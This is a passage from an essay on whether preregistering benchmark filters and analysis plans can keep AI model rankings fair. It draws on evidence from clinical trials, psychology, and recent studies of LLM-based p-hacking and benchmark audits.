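In medicine, the change was larger. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. All the later trials had registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

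Registration required investigators to name their main outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so their investigators might have reported a success if they had been free to choose the outcome afterwards. An evaluator who picks a filter after seeing the scores has the same kind of freedom.

Kaplan and Irvin say their design cannot show that registration caused the change. They found no sign that tougher comparisons explained it, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

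Another doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Their investigators must have registered partway through, in some cases perhaps after they already had data. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at publication, but it wasn't a commitment made before the work began.

### Do researchers keep to their plans?

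Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked early papers that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They found 38 plans but could use only 27, because they couldn't clearly identify or access the final version of four, and seven lacked basic details such as the statistical analysis or sample size.

Of the 27 studies, two followed their plans fully and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 (89%) had at least one departure that the paper did not fully disclose. In 12 of them, the undisclosed changes concerned exclusion criteria, the closest equivalent to filtering benchmark items. Some researchers added reasons to exclude data, and others left out reasons they had registered.

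Claesen and colleagues did not measure whether these changes affected the conclusions, and some of the departures they found were trivial, such as one study recruiting 81 children instead of 80. The papers also date from 2015 to 2017, when preregistration was new to most psychologists. Even so, a public plan did not ensure that authors reported their exclusions.

Claesen and colleagues struggled to compare preregistered plans with papers because authors changed their terminology or described the same analysis in different detail. Lists of benchmark items are easier to compare. If an evaluator registers a list of item numbers and later publishes both that list and the list of scored items, a short program can find every difference, though someone still has to run it.

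### Early attempts in machine learning

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe these and similar efforts as small, with few submissions, and note that AI research venues do not require preregistration.

Preregistration is difficult in machine learning partly because researchers often can't choose a method until they have tried several. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman et al., 2023) therefore divides the plan into two parts. Before training a model, researchers register the problem, the data and the measure of success. After training and validation, but before touching the test data, they register the final method and report any changes to the first part, including how they filtered the data.

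*Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post by a co-author, shows why the first part matters. A model that predicts whether a social media post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, because few posts do. A model that predicts the number of reposts, using unfiltered data, explains only about 35% of the variation. Researchers could report either result in a paper about whether popularity is predictable.

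Six PhD students tried the two-part plan on a problem about depression in teenagers. The researchers explained the purpose of preregistration and guided the students through it. When the students were then asked what they would have done if the test score had disappointed them, three still described steps that could have made the final score misleading, such as adjusting the model and testing it again on the same data. Six people are too few to estimate how common this is, but their answers suggest that filling in a form does not by itself change habits.

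### Preregistering for the next model

A newer approach makes it harder to see results early. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register their whole procedure and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't adjust the procedure to suit that model because they don't have access to it when they register.

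Thomas and colleagues tested this on research that uses language models to label data, rather than on benchmark rankings. In both tasks they chose, the finding a dishonest researcher might want was false. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by a person or by AI. The researchers treated them all as human-written because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, a model compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and said which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs.

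They tried 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the model's settings and whether items came one at a time or in batches. A configuration counted as a successful "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

After testing 14 models, Thomas and colleagues registered the plan on 25 March 2026. Grok 4.20, the first eligible release, came out six days later. Seven hacks had worked on GPT 5.4, the newest model before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. Thomas and colleagues disclose that their plan left GPT 5.4 off its list of models already tested. The omission doesn't seem to have made the result look better, since five hacks had worked on GPT 5.3, the newest model on the list, and all five failed on Grok 4.20.

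Across the 20 models in the study, hacks did not carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases on the reviews and 32 of 44 cases on the diaries.

#### Why the hacks failed to carry over

Many of the diary hacks were probably luck. A result of 53% is only three percentage points above an even split. Thomas and colleagues note that an ordinary significance test would require 59%, and only two of the diary results reach that.

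Their full table supports this explanation. On the diaries, 24% of all usable results crossed the 53% line. Configurations that had crossed it on one model did so on the next 27% of the time, so an earlier success barely helped predict a later one. On the reviews, the figures were 12% and 26%, which suggests that some of those hacks did exploit weaknesses shared by several models.

Preregistration is meant to remove lucky results, so this is evidence in its favour. It is weaker evidence that preregistration would correct lasting biases. A filter that favours one company's models could easily favour that company's next model too, and registering the filter beforehand would not prevent this.

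#### What later models showed

Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations. Grok 4.20 had five successful hacks across the two tasks. A researcher who waited for Grok 4.20 and then tried every configuration could have found a false result, so the protection came from committing in advance rather than from newer models being more robust.

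An evaluator could apply the same idea to a benchmark by registering the items, the exclusion rules and a rule for choosing the models, such as the next general-purpose release from each of two companies. Thomas and colleagues calculate that someone who registered on a random day during their study would have waited a median of 10.3 days for an eligible model from any of four companies. Waiting for releases from two particular companies would take longer.

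The method protects only against people who can't use the model before its release. The model's developer can, and may have run it on the benchmark many times.

### A registered audit with 147 amendments

*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) addresses benchmark rankings more directly. It examines how comparisons depend on choices such as the scoring method, the version of the answer key and the threshold for accepting a prediction. In one case, two systems had to identify relationships described in 498 documents. Lu et al. measured how much better each system did when a relationship appeared within one sentence than when it was spread over several.

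With the original answer key, this difference was 0.031 larger for the first system than for the second. With a revised key and the same answers from both systems, it was 0.005 smaller. That gap is too close to zero to show a real difference, so revising the key reduced a clear lead to a near tie.

The audit has a public record of 147 amendments, each with a timestamp and a one-line summary. Lu and colleagues also kept predictions that failed and labelled the change of order above as exploratory. They disclose that they developed their proposed method for ranking systems after freezing the plan. Without those labels, a reader might have taken the most striking results for confirmed predictions.

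The record also shows how much work a registered plan can create. Few readers will check 147 amendments to see which were minor corrections and which could have affected a result. But the audit covered nine families of tasks, so an evaluator comparing two models on one benchmark should need far fewer amendments.

### Objections to preregistering benchmark comparisons

#### "Fixed test sets leave little freedom"

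*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* partly supports this objection. It compares kinds of research by how easily researchers can repeat a test and how many defensible choices they have. Traditional benchmarks are easy to rerun, but the paper treats them as safer than experiments on AI agents because fixed test sets and standard metrics limit the choices.

In practice, though, many test sets are not fixed. Evaluators have used several different subsets of SWE-bench Verified, and they also choose different prompts and software.

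The objection holds when one evaluator runs every item under a standard setup. If the evaluator can drop items, preregistration could prevent them from choosing which ones to drop after seeing the results. The gain would probably be smaller than in psychology, where flexible analysis produces far more false positives than optional filters do in benchmark comparisons.

#### "The results are already public"

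An evaluator who compares two released models may know their scores before writing a preregistration plan. On SWE-bench Verified, anyone can download item-level results for many systems and see which exclusions would favour which system. In such cases, a timestamp on the plan is weak evidence that the evaluator chose the exclusions without knowing their effect.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they review published studies, but many register their reviews anyway, in a database called PROSPERO. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* points out that this limits how much reviewers can later change which studies and outcomes count. This helps, but registration can't show that the reviewers hadn't read the studies first.

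For models with public results, this objection is mostly right. An evaluator would do better to report results under every defensible filter and use preregistration only for new models or unpublished items.

#### "A laboratory can run first and register later"

A developer could try ten filters, pick the one that puts its model ahead, and then register that filter as the plan. The ranking would be just as biased as one without preregistration, but it would look more trustworthy.

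*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* quotes economists who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The paper replies that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because cost no longer discourages people from trying many versions. It also proposes requiring researchers to disclose what they tested before registering. Hiding earlier tests would then be a clear lie rather than an omission, and leaked records could expose it.

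Registries also discourage people from filing many plans and revealing only the successful one. Thomas and colleagues mention that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF eventually makes every plan public. Neither measure prevents unregistered runs on a company's own computers.

The blog post about Hofman's project calls preregistration "still an honor system", which is fair when developers test their own models, because they could try alternatives before registering a plan. Preregistration can rule this out only if an outsider controls the items or the run.

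#### "Broken items surface only in use"

The audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that even careful checking can miss broken items, so evaluators can't list them all in advance. But they can specify in a plan which kinds of fault justify removal and who will judge them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* also recommends setting rules in advance for experiments that depend on pilot results, such as replacing the items if pilot accuracy is above 90%.

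If the rules turn out to be inadequate, the evaluator can break them openly. Van den Akker and colleagues realised late that their registered analysis treated the two groups of studies unequally. They changed it, explained why, and reported both versions, which gave almost the same answer. One of the studies that Claesen and colleagues examined took the same approach to four participants who had ignored the instructions. The objection is therefore a good reason to allow disclosed changes, but not to abandon registered plans.

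#### "Plans slow a field that changes monthly"

According to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, researchers report that preregistration can cause stress and lengthen projects, but generally still recommend it. It doesn't seem to delay publication. Van den Akker and colleagues found that journals took an average of 258 days to accept preregistered papers and 269 days for others.

Those times are long for AI, where a model may have a successor within months. An evaluator can save time by registering one standing plan for a leaderboard and applying it to every new model, so the plan is ready when a model is released. The delay is a better argument against registering a separate plan for each quick internal test, where nobody intends to publish a ranking.

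#### "Exploration finds real problems"

People found many of the faults in benchmarks by looking through results without a fixed plan. Preregistration would do harm if it discouraged this, but in principle it lets researchers explore as much as they like if they label the findings as exploratory.

Some evidence suggests that registered work need not be less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The researchers rated the registered reports higher for rigour and no lower for novelty or creativity. But they could rate only papers that existed, so the study can't show whether strict plans had discouraged anyone from attempting a discovery.

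For benchmarks, the conflict is easy to avoid. An evaluator who discovers a new kind of fault can report it immediately and use it to improve the next version of the test. Until then, the evaluator can publish the registered comparison alongside the corrected one.

### What other safeguards catch

Preregistration shows when someone chose a filter, but not whether the filter was fair. Other safeguards can reveal problems that preregistration does not.

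| Safeguard | What it catches that preregistration can miss | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing item-level results | A biased filter chosen in advance, or a scoring mistake | Filters the evaluator tried and did not report |
| Reporting every filter | A lead that depends on one defensible choice | Filters left off the list |
| Independent evaluators | A developer's private trials and extra effort for its own model | The evaluator's own conflicts of interest |
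| Private items with a public design | Models that have memorised the test | Faulty or biased items that outsiders can't see |

Item-level results can show when a filter model puts one competitor at a disadvantage, even if the evaluator preregistered that model in a flawless plan. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* objects that openness relies on reviewers to check the work, and they may lack the time or money to repeat an experiment. This problem matters less for filters than for prompts, because readers can undo a filter without rerunning the models.

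**Reporting every filter** is the best option for models whose results are already public, since it doesn't depend on when the evaluator chose the filters. But someone has to decide what "every" includes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. Some versions showed a strong effect and others showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check. Thomas and colleagues make the same criticism of robustness tests in general. Registering the list of filters beforehand would solve this, so full reporting works better when combined with preregistration.

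**Independent evaluators** can treat competing models equally, which a developer's plan for testing its own model can't ensure. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite NIST's long-running test of face recognition software. NIST ran every company's software on the same data, which it kept secret from the companies, and published detailed results. As a government agency, it had no commercial interest in who won.

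Some outside evaluators are less independent. Truong and colleagues note that Scale AI runs leaderboards and supplies training data to clients, whose models might benefit if that data resembled the test. Independent evaluators must also decide for themselves how to handle broken items, so they have as much reason to preregister as developers do, and their plans would be more credible.

**Private items with a public design** address the problem of models seeing test questions in training, which no plan for analysing results can fix. Truong and colleagues recount a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and none of ten recent ones, probably because it had seen the older ones in training. They propose that benchmark builders keep the questions and answers secret but publish what the test measures and the evidence that it works.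 Their example is the SAT, the US college admissions test, whose organisers keep current questions confidential and publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

Keeping questions secret is harder when testing AI models than when testing students. To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the company could record it. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing questions regularly, but each replacement changes the item set and could change the ranking.

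Their proposal also leaves the status of filters unclear. They class the method for combining item results into a score as private content, yet elsewhere say that scoring methods should be public. If the exclusion rules were part of the private content, readers could not know that a filter existed. The benchmark's builder could publish the rules, and the number of items each one removed, without revealing any questions. An outside auditor could then check the private items against a list the builder had registered before testing the models.
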